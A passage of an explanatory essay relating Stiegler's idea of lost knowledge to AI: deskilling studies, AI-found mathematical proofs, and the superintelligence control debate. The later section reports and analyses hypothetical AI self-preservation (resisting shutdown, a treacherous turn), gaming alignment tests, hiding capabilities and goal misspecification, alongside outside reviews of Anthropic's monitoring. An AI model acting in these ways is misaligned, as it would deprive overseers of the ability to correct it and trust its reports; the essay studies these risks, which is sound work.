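Shen and Tamkin then looked at how each person had used the assistant. Those who had it write everything, or kept asking it to fix their errors, scored below 40% on average. Those who asked it about concepts and wrote the code themselves scored at least 65%. So did a few who let it write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the result. This last group handed over a skill and then regained the knowledge, which Stiegler thought proletarianized workers cannot do.

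However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have scored well anyway. In the Turkish school the researchers decided who got which chatbot, so their evidence about the manner of use is much stronger. The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so, like the Turkish exams, it did not measure what people remembered a month later.

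A programming team may lose knowledge before the loss shows in any one member. Since 1992, programmers have used the term "technical debt" for the extra work later caused by releasing code before it is mature. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes how researchers have adapted the metaphor to AI. Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its own software. If three people each ask an assistant to change one part of a program, all three changes may work while nobody can explain how they fit together. This is closer to Stiegler's concern than a low quiz score is, because he thought of knowledge as something people hold and pass on together.

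### Lost, or never learned?

Stiegler defined proletarianization as the loss of knowledge, but only the Polish endoscopists in these experiments seem to have lost a skill they already had. The Turkish students and the programmers instead failed to learn something they would otherwise have learned.

A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps can probably recover the skill by practising, whereas someone who never learned to search for them has no skill to recover. If experts retire and their successors learned with AI without acquiring the skill, the profession gradually loses it even though no individual did. Apprentices are therefore probably at greater risk than the experts whom Stiegler worried about in his third stage of proletarianization.

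The Turkish experiment suggests that people can often take knowledge back in, as Stiegler's criterion requires, when a tool is designed for that purpose, but that many will not do so unprompted. It is much less clear whether the losses persist. The tutoring data suggest that some do, while the Norwegian data suggest that a doctor can use AI for a hundred or more examinations and then work as well as before.

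The criterion also allows the new knowledge to differ from the old skill, but the experiments tested only the old skill. A programmer who did badly on the Trio quiz may have become better at specifying a task for an AI system or at testing what it produces, neither of which the quiz covered.

None of these experiments tests Alombert's central claim. To do that, researchers would have to measure how well people write unaided, let some of them use a chatbot for a year or more, and measure again. They would need to judge both whether each person's writing had become worse and whether it had become less distinctive. They would then have to take the chatbot away for several months to see whether the ability came back. The MIT experiment resembles a very small version of the first part of such a study, but participants wrote on set topics, and the researchers did not measure their unaided writing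 before they began to use ChatGPT.

### The case for offloading

Many psychologists would describe everything above as *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head to reduce mental effort. People do it when they write a shopping list or count on their fingers. On this view, forgetting what a device will store is sensible because it frees the mind for other things.

Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone (2015) demonstrated the benefit in an experiment. Participants studied a list of words in one computer file and then another list in a second file. When they could save the first file before opening the second, they remembered more of the second list. The benefit disappeared when they could not rely on the computer to save the file.

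Calculators are the best precedent in education. Teachers once feared that calculators would ruin students' arithmetic. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as other students. The exception was fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where prolonged use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

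This is good evidence against the view that every device weakens the mind, but it counts less against Stiegler and Alombert, who don't hold that view. The students with calculators also still had ordinary lessons, the kind of organised practice Stiegler recommended.

Using a chatbot may also differ from ordinary offloading. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but a chatbot can take over the whole problem. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* similarly compares chatbots with search engines. Someone who uses Google follows her own train of thought from link to link, whereas someone who asks a chatbot consults it like an oracle. This could explain why the search-engine users at MIT had no trouble quoting their essays.

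Some offloading seems to weaken the ability that people stop using. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation most had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, heavier use in the meantime was associated with a steeper decline, but 13 people are too few to settle the matter. A defender of offloading can also reply that drivers with phones seldom need to find their own way.

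The same defender might ask why doctors should preserve a skill at which a machine is better. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written case descriptions. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This suggests that doctors who insist on their own judgement may sometimes do patients a disservice, though it helped the model that somebody had already examined the patient and written up the case.

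The offloading reply is weakest where people have to check the machine's work. Nobody expects a driver to verify the route, but hospitals and software companies rely on people to notice when an AI system is wrong, as do many plans for preventing loss of control over AI. Programmers need debugging skills to find errors in AI-written code, and debugging is where Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind. Sánchez reports that doctors' accuracy dropped sharply when an AI gave them incorrect suggestions, and that even doctors trained in AI literacy followed bad advice. General knowledge about AI therefore does not seem to be enough, and a doctor also needs to know enough medicine to recognize a wrong suggestion.

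Better AI does not remove this problem, because people who check a very reliable system get little practice at finding mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Automation leaves operators to handle rare emergencies, which require the most skill, but takes away the routine work through which they used to acquire it. Airlines have known this for decades and make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. In 2013, after finding an increase in manual flying errors, the US Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. A hospital could similarly switch off the polyp software for some examinations and record what its doctors find.

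## Machine-made mathematical proofs and the claim that computers cannot invent

Stiegler thought computers could analyse what people already knew but could not bring about a *bifurcation*, his word for a real change of direction. Mathematicians use the word more narrowly. If someone pushes on both ends of a plastic ruler, it stays straight until the force passes a certain level, then bows to one side. That switch is a bifurcation. Engineers have known how to calculate when it will happen since the eighteenth century, so Stiegler could not have got his claim from the mathematics.

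For Stiegler, an invention is a change that nothing in the record of the past makes likely. In the manuscript of a fourth volume of *Technics and Time*, quoted in Ross's *Too Soon / Too Late* (2023), he wrote of a tendency towards what is "improbable in the most improbable sense". For example, someone with a century of candle sales records could forecast next year's sales quite well, but would have no reason to forecast the light bulb.

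In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Stiegler had died by then, and the philosophers who took up his question wrote before these results, so applying their claims to the new proofs goes beyond what they themselves argued.

### Three views of ChatGPT

Ross, who translated many of Stiegler's books into English, gave a memorial lecture on the third anniversary of Stiegler's death. In it, he compared three answers to the question of whether systems like ChatGPT do more than follow instructions very fast.

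Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo hold that machines "do not learn or invent". They argue that a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question only because its makers added randomness. In *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter for a 2025 book, Longo explains that a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. After "Marie's favourite dish is", for example, "pizza" gets a higher probability than "wood". If the program always chose the most probable word, the same question would always get the same answer. Developers therefore let it draw at random from the most probable few, which Longo thinks they did to create an illusion of creativity. He compares the results to hurricanes, which take new and unpredictable shapes but which nobody calls creative. Longo thinks that invention depends on risks like the one a jazz singer takes when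 she changes a few notes of a standard in front of her audience.

Catherine Malabou, a French philosopher known for her work on brain plasticity, used to think that only brains could reshape themselves, but she now sees "a creative dimension" in machine learning. Her example is new moves in the board game go. The best known came in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

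Yuk Hui, who wrote his doctorate under Stiegler, argues that ChatGPT does "more than just pattern matching". He calls learning machines *recursive* because they use their results to improve the model that produces the next ones. A music box, by contrast, is unchanged after playing its tune. Hui concludes that the old opposition between mechanisms and organisms no longer describes learning machines.

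Ross's view is closest to that of Alombert and Longo. He returns to Stiegler's listener, who hears the same record differently the second time, without any randomizer, because the first hearing has changed her. Ross calls this return of old memories with a new meaning *recurrence*, and thinks it has almost nothing in common with recursion in a computer.

His contrast works for a finished model, which does not change when it answers a question. It works less well for a model in training, because when developers train it on the same passage twice, the first pass alters the numbers that determine how it processes the second. Ross can still reply that the listener, unlike the model, wants something from the song. This seems to be his main objection, since he spends much of the rest of the lecture on desire.

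Alombert and Longo's point about randomness does not prove that computers cannot invent. It shows that a difference between two answers is no sign of creativity, but either answer could still contain something new. If a program solved an open problem, its proof would be new even if the program printed the same one every time.

### Seventeen million lines

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied a function that encodes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. He conjectured that all its zeros, apart from a set that is easy to describe, lie on a single line. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given point stays very close to a known estimate. This conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

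On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, rather than as a paper in English. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

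On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the proof in a much shorter version of about 76,000 lines. It passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for whole numbers. Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That proof uses a function with repeated zeros, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate it with a chain of theta lifts, a technique for carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another. To deal with primes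 up to some number X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a proof about how many steps it takes to multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two tables with n rows each. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and researchers have been lowering the exponent since. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. OpenAI's AI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4. For tables with 10,000 rows, that means roughly a billion steps instead of the school method's trillion, ignoring constant factors.

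The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident the exponent was 2. The machine's result contradicted what these many experts believed. This is awkward for Longo, who argues that language models impose averages, a kind of mechanized common sense, whereas people invent by going against common sense.

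Longo also wrote that language models cannot produce proofs by contradiction, in which a mathematician supposes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that on 23 November, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This means that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications that computes a quantity called the permanent of a matrix must grow faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. Mathematicians usually prove that something is impossible by contradiction, so this supposed limit seems no better founded than the other.

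### What is left of the claim

Longo thinks new mathematical proofs generally require new concepts and structures. If so, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis probably contains some, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains its "new ideas". Otherwise, mathematicians can make great discoveries without new concepts, and invention matters less to mathematics than he thought. He could credit the concepts to Alpöge, who directed the work, but Alpöge attributes much of its final stage to Claude.

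The claim that computers can only rearrange what people have already found is false, at least in mathematics. Malabou was right that they can produce something new, and Hui's description explains this better than Longo's. Longo describes a language model as a probability distribution over existing text. But developers now also train models by letting them attempt problems and reinforcing the attempts that pass a check. Lean supplies a similar check while a system searches for a proof. Such a system starts from existing text, and the checks let it move beyond that text without going wrong.

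One can still make the weaker claim that people choose the problems and care about the answers. Riemann posed his question, and Alpöge called it a guiding light that he had now lost. But machines may soon choose problems too. In the 1980s, a program called Graffiti was already generating conjectures in graph theory that mathematicians thought worth proving, and a system that writes a proof millions of lines long has to choose many intermediate goals. Researchers can test whether machines choose good problems by seeing which ones mathematicians take up.

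Longo and Ross trace meaning to the aims of living beings, who have something to lose. No proof a machine produces can show whether it has such aims, because a system that cared about the primes and one that did not could print the same file. The claim that machines do not care can still be held as a view about what machines are, but it no longer implies much about what they can do.

Even a spectacular proof may not be a bifurcation in Stiegler's sense, since it answers an old question. Longo's best example of scientific invention is describing the solar system from the point of view of the Sun, which changed the questions astronomers asked. An AI system would do something comparable if mathematicians dropped their old questions for ones its work had raised. This has not clearly happened yet. But Stiegler ruled out the possibility because he thought systems built from records of the past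 could only continue the past, and this reason has become much weaker. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, instead called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. This worry applies whether or not the machine cares about the answer.

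### A tool and a proxy

Stiegler also feared that people would lose knowledge to machines, and mathematicians have raised much the same concern. On 11 September 2026, a week after AI solved another of the field's biggest problems, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

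The medallists explained that a solution used to be good evidence of understanding, because nobody could solve a famous problem without new insights. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also chose problems to develop their students' skills. An AI system can produce the solution without any of this, and the medallists feared that the "human transmission chain between mathematicians" would be lost. That chain resembles the circuit that Stiegler says proletarianization breaks.

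Mathematicians risk losing practice, though not knowledge of how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which none of them had. Students, like other apprentices, probably have more to lose than their professors, who already learned to do research by spending months stuck on problems.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes (*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). People produced the classification of finite simple groups over decades, and its thousands of pages are too many for any one mathematician to absorb fully. He suggests that a "village of mathematicians" can interpret AI proofs too.

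Nguyen is right that mathematicians already accept collective knowledge, and Stiegler accepted it too. But when each part of the classification appeared, at least one of its authors understood it. When Alpöge released his proof on 20 November, he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it, and no other mathematician could explain all of it either. He intends to study it and write it up properly.

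This makes credit harder to assign. The medallists complained that companies announce results too quickly to cite the work they build on, which raises questions of attribution and plagiarism. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, asks what counts as an AI discovery when OpenAI's agents reach a solution in 88 hours after years of human research. Mathematicians have no settled way of crediting such proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge alone, while Rubinstein refers to the "Alpöge/Claude proof".

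The dispute is partly about prestige, but readers also go to an author with questions. Claude can answer questions about a proof too, but readers need to know enough to tell when its answers are wrong.

### Is a proof that nobody has read knowledge?

A person reading one line a second without sleep would need more than six months to read Alpöge's original file and 21 hours to read the short version. They could read either without understanding it. By Stiegler's standard, the file is only a tertiary retention, and becomes knowledge when people can explain it, question it and use it to do something else. The computer checks establish that the theorem is true, which is valuable in itself because many other theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. But people can rely on a result without knowing why it holds, as banks relied on credit ratings.

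Rubinstein has begun to turn the proof into a form people can study. He wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The guide is unfinished, and the draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, none of which it proves outright.

The results OpenAI had released on 6 October were in a similar state at first. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impression in *The Mathocalypse*: the text read like the work of someone on psychedelics, naming earlier results without explaining their use. He wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost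 none of the 372 results.

Another of that autumn's proofs turned out better. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits and consults the string T times. The probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, then the next influential one, and so on until the remaining bits hardly matter. For most inputs it would consult the string at most polynomially more times than the quantum computer, so the quantum computer could not have an exponential advantage.

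The startup Physical Superintelligence announced the proof on 6 November in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Its research system had found the proof using an Anthropic model that is not public, and the company had shared it with four experts at MIT and Stanford before the announcement. The next day, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explained the argument in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They divided it into four main steps and related each to earlier work on yes-or-no functions and combinatorics. They also chose to prove a weaker numerical bound so that the main ideas would be clearer, which they could not have done by merely copying the original proof.

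By Stiegler's criterion, these four internalized the knowledge, with help from Anthropic's public models. The technology that had created the gap in understanding also helped close it, as a pharmakon can when skilled people use it.

Their success has limits. Two days after the announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he had not yet understood the proof, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. It also helped that the four knew the surrounding field and had a proof that people could explain in fewer than thirty pages. At four experts for each proof, OpenAI's 372 results would have occupied almost 1,500 people. Aaronson wondered when, if ever, mathematicians would have time to digest it all.

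Career incentives are an obstacle as well as time, because mathematicians have mostly won jobs by proving new theorems. Blanc and colleagues took no money from either company, and they do not intend to publish their explanation in a journal or at a conference. If machines keep proving new theorems, universities will have to start hiring people for explaining them.

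## Superintelligence as a hazard to be controlled

An AI agent with internet access keeps acting while its overseers try to work out what it is doing, and alignment researchers fear that such a system could one day stop people from correcting it. The best-known account of this fear is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) and proposed a solution.

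### The argument in four steps

In outline, Bostrom and Russell argue as follows:

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
2. Developers find it hard to give a system exactly the goal they have in mind.
3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually achieve more with more resources, and it can achieve nothing once it stops running.
4. So a system that is better than its overseers at the relevant tasks may resist correction, and may succeed.

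"Pursuing a goal" here means choosing actions that make some result more likely. A chess program does this without wanting to win. Stiegler defined intelligence in much the same way in his Shanghai lecture, so he had little reason to deny that machines can pursue goals.

Russell illustrates the difficulty of specifying a goal with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. An AI agent asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do so by making appointments harder to book. A more intelligent agent would not necessarily do better, because, according to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A very capable agent might understand that the hospital wanted to treat more patients and still shorten the list this way.

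Bostrom calls the claim about resources *instrumental convergence*, because systems with different goals converge on the same means. In Russell's example, a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. This reason follows from its goal, so nobody has to program a survival instinct. Simple counting suggests why many goals might give a system the same reason. Suppose a system can bring about ten outcomes, and it is switched off in only one of them. If its goal ranks the ten at random, there is a nine in ten chance that the system is still running in the top-ranked outcome.

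Bostrom also argued that good behaviour in testing is weak evidence of what a system will do once it is stronger. A system that is weaker than its overseers has a reason to cooperate, because they would correct it if it didn't. He used the term *treacherous turn* for the point at which a system stops cooperating because it is strong enough to resist correction.

### When a machine should leave its off switch alone

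Russell's solution is to build machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's decisions as evidence about it. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues worked out when such a machine would let people switch it off.

Suppose an AI agent has a plan for reorganising a company's files. It estimates a 60% chance that the plan will help the company, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that the plan will do harm, which is worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is:

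0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switching itself off is worth 0. The agent can also wait for a manager to decide. If she always knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it when it helps and switch the agent off when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent that cares only about the company's interests should therefore wait and leave the switch alone.

Real managers make mistakes. If this one judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth:

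6q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 only if q is above 0.6. In general, when the possible benefit and harm are equal, the agent should wait only if the manager is more likely to be right than the plan is to be good. An agent that is 95% sure of its plan should defer only to a manager who is right more than 95% of the time.

Stiegler's concern about lost knowledge applies to Russell's solution, which relies on people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. If a manager has not looked at her company's files for years, the agent has less reason to wait for her decision. Developers could avoid this by making the agent obey the off switch regardless of what it calculates. But they would then have to specify obedience correctly, and the agent would still gain nothing from her judgement.

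### Philosophical objections

Some philosophers think there is no control problem to solve. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that a machine as intelligent as a person would require a mathematical model of the human mind, which nobody can produce because the mind is too complex. They thought machines would never master ordinary conversation. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which its engineers had built without a model of the mind by training a network on text. Landgrebe and Smith can still deny that ChatGPT understands anything, but the control argument depends on what a system can do.

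Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two senses. His claim that machines will surpass people altogether requires *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. But when he claims that intelligence can go with any goal, he needs the word to mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is only skill at finding means. A machine with general intelligence might question whether shortening a waiting list is worth doing.

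A superintelligent AI might question its goal, but it would have to judge the goal by some standard, and nothing guarantees that the standard would be a human one. The control argument also works for an AI with only instrumental intelligence, provided it has enough of it. Müller and Cannon accept that such an AI could do very serious damage. Their distinction between instrumental and general intelligence resembles the one Stiegler took from Kant between understanding and reason. In those terms, a powerful agent with only instrumental intelligence would have understanding without reason.

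J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) makes the most careful objection, using decision theory to test instrumental convergence. He assumes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices are then more likely to be rational. He finds that the agent tends to leave less to chance, protect its existing desires and keep more options open. He does not find a general tendency to acquire resources or improve itself, and he concludes that the tendencies he does find give only weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

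This weakens the claim about resources, but an agent that protects its desires and keeps its options open already has two reasons to resist correction. Developers also do not choose goals at random. They train agents to finish long tasks, which usually require time, money or computing power. Gallow does show that nobody can deduce a catastrophe from the concept of a goal, so researchers have to study how actual systems behave.

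### What outside reviewers could confirm

More than a hundred experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the evidence in the International AI Safety Report of February 2026. They judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at some of the relevant abilities. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they consider autonomous systems particularly risky because people find it harder to step in and limit the damage.

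The trade magazine Computer Weekly covers loss of control under the same heading as malfunctions. Heise online reports that the experts class threats to human autonomy as a systemic risk, along with AI's effects on jobs. The experts therefore recognise a danger close to the one Stiegler describes, but they put it in a different category from loss of control.

AI companies have begun to argue publicly that their own systems are not about to escape control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes this case in eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to act unnoticed. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful goals that affect a model's behaviour in general. The report also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm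 if Anthropic were wrong.

Anthropic bases its judgement of "very unlikely" on four weaker ones, which concern its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how those models behave. Their combined strength depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. If each misses a hidden problem a quarter of the time and they fail independently, all four will miss it about once in 256 cases. If they share a blind spot, they could all miss it as often as once in four. Anthropic warns that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could be such a blind spot.

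METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

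Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. They thought the models were not yet capable enough for a failure to be catastrophic. They did not find that Anthropic had solved the problem of specifying goals, or that its models had no reason to resist correction, so their agreement may not hold for more capable models.

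AI models' abilities may also be growing. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access to Anthropic's private data than before, again rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. However, METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research and development. If AI speeds up AI research, the models' limited ability will soon stop being a good reason for confidence.

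Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them. She finds AI companies' safety claims too vague to verify, and wants outside investigators to publish enough of their evidence for other scientists to form their own view.

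### Stiegler's detour through Kevin Kelly

Judging whether a system is more capable than its overseers requires a way to compare them. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, denied that "smarter than humans" means anything. In his Shanghai lecture, Stiegler turned to Bostrom by way of this essay.

Kelly accuses Bostrom of treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at the low end and geniuses at the high end. Zoologists have no test that correctly ranks a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it cannot do most of what people do. Kelly prefers the biologist David Hillis's circular family tree, which places all living species, people and bacteria alike, on its outer rim. He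 thinks artificial minds will be new varieties on a rim of their own, better than people at some things and worse at others.

Stiegler accepted the circle but thought it left out the most important event, when a species began to make organs outside its body. Kelly lists many kinds of human thinking, including the nervous system in the gut, without mentioning books or instruments. He even describes the aeroplane, with its fixed wings and propellers, as a kind of flight that biology never produced. For Stiegler this is exosomatization, which Kelly describes without recognizing it.

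Stiegler also thought that Kelly had confused functions with faculties. A calculator performs a function, but judging whether its result is reliable enough to use in building a bridge is a faculty, which engineers learn from one another and exercise together. On this view, comparing one brain with one machine ignores the society in which people learn to think.

The two men also disagreed about what a machine would need to think like a person. Kelly said it would need tissue like ours. Stiegler replied that human thought also depends on what the dead have left behind, such as the books in the library of Trinity College Dublin. Stiegler's view makes AI look less alien than Kelly expected, because developers train language models on this kind of inheritance.

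The lecture is a poor guide to Bostrom, though. Stiegler presented Kelly as taking up one of Bostrom's theses, but Kelly names Bostrom only as an example of the mistake. Stiegler did not discuss what Bostrom says about goals, resources or resistance to correction. He also did not share Kelly's doubt that machines could surpass people. He said that building machines that can beat humans "is the very goal of exosomatization", and asked why anyone would make a bow and arrow that was no quicker than a person. He was interested in what happens to people afterwards.

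### A burglar does not need to cook

Kelly is right that minds differ in many ways, but the control argument does not require intelligence to be measured on a single scale. Bostrom listed the abilities that would matter most, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. A system that was much better than its overseers at several of these could be hard to control even if some animals were better than it at other tasks.

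In his Technium essay, Kelly concedes that AI systems will exceed people in many dimensions. He denies only that any single system will do everything better, and he compares AI systems to physical machines, none of which can beat an average person at every physical task. This is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion, because a machine such as a tank can be dangerous without being able to do everything a person can.

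Kelly's stronger argument is that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do none of it very well. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that many of the trade-offs that constrain human thought come from biology and need not limit machines. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a company can build a larger data centre. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, also finds Kelly unconvincing and expects superhuman AI eventually, quite possibly within our lifetimes.

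Kelly's argument against "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, is stronger. Nobody can cure ageing just by reading what biologists have published, because a cure also needs experiments, and cells take time to grow. This limits how fast an AI system could transform the physical world. It is less reassuring about control, since a system doesn't need laboratory experiments to copy itself to another computer or persuade an employee to help it.

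Kelly's objection still offers useful advice. To judge whether a system is dangerous, one should measure its particular abilities rather than rank it on a single scale of intelligence. Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is consistent with this advice, whether or not Kelly influenced it.

### Two descriptions of the same machine

The alignment community and Stiegler's followers can look at the same AI system and describe different things:

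| | Alignment | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | An agent that may pursue the wrong goal | An organ outside the body that people think with |
| Where harm comes from | A wrong goal combined with enough ability | Knowledge that people hand over and do not take back in |
| Who changes | The system, during training | The people who use it |
| How long it takes | Perhaps weeks, once a system is capable enough | Years or generations |
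| What counts as safety | People can correct or stop the system | People can understand, criticise and redesign it |
| Who should act | AI companies, outside evaluators and governments | Schools, professions, local communities and lawmakers |

An AI system can be safe in one of these two senses but not the other. Suppose a system obeys every instruction, but the officials who instruct it no longer know enough to ask for anything except what it recommends. An alignment researcher could report that the officials can stop it at any time, but Stiegler would have called them proletarianized. Conversely, a team of engineers might understand exactly how a system works and still be too slow to stop it.

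The two groups also disagree about whom to trust. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends what he calls a "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds the technology responsibly can raise standards for the whole industry, and that it has much more influence at the frontier. Stiegler distrusted remedies that let the companies selling a product set the pace of change, because he thought people need time to adopt a technique. Cotra stands somewhere between them. She wants the industry to share enforceable standards that outside scientists help write, because these scientists stand to lose from a catastrophe and would gain much less than the companies' employees from going faster.

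### Whose values, and when?

A follower of Stiegler can object that alignment researchers treat human values as fixed while AI is changing them. Suppose an assistant chooses a woman's news and drafts her messages. In the first month she accepts 70% of its suggestions, and after five years she accepts 95%. Its makers may conclude that it has learned what she wants, but she may instead have come to want what it suggests, which would produce the same increase.

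Alignment researchers have recognized this problem but have not agreed on an answer. Russell warned in *Human Compatible* that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making its users more predictable than by learning what they like. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues (2024) compared eight definitions of what it could mean to align a system with preferences that the system itself can influence. Each definition either gave the system an incentive to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be of much use.

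Another reply is that a system should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, rather than at what they want now. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in 2004, and Bostrom discussed it at length. It would rule out a system that makes people want less by keeping them ignorant. But someone has to decide what counts as knowing more, and if people learn most of what they know from AI systems, those systems will have influenced that decision.

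Stiegler believed that tools have always changed people and that there is no original set of values to protect, so he cannot simply say that AI should leave human values alone. Writing changed what people wanted from a law, and he was glad it did. He therefore needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Under his criterion of knowledge, a change is better if people can understand how it came about and could still reverse it. The woman with the assistant, for example, could do without it for a month, choose her own news, and see whether she still agreed with the choices it had made for her.

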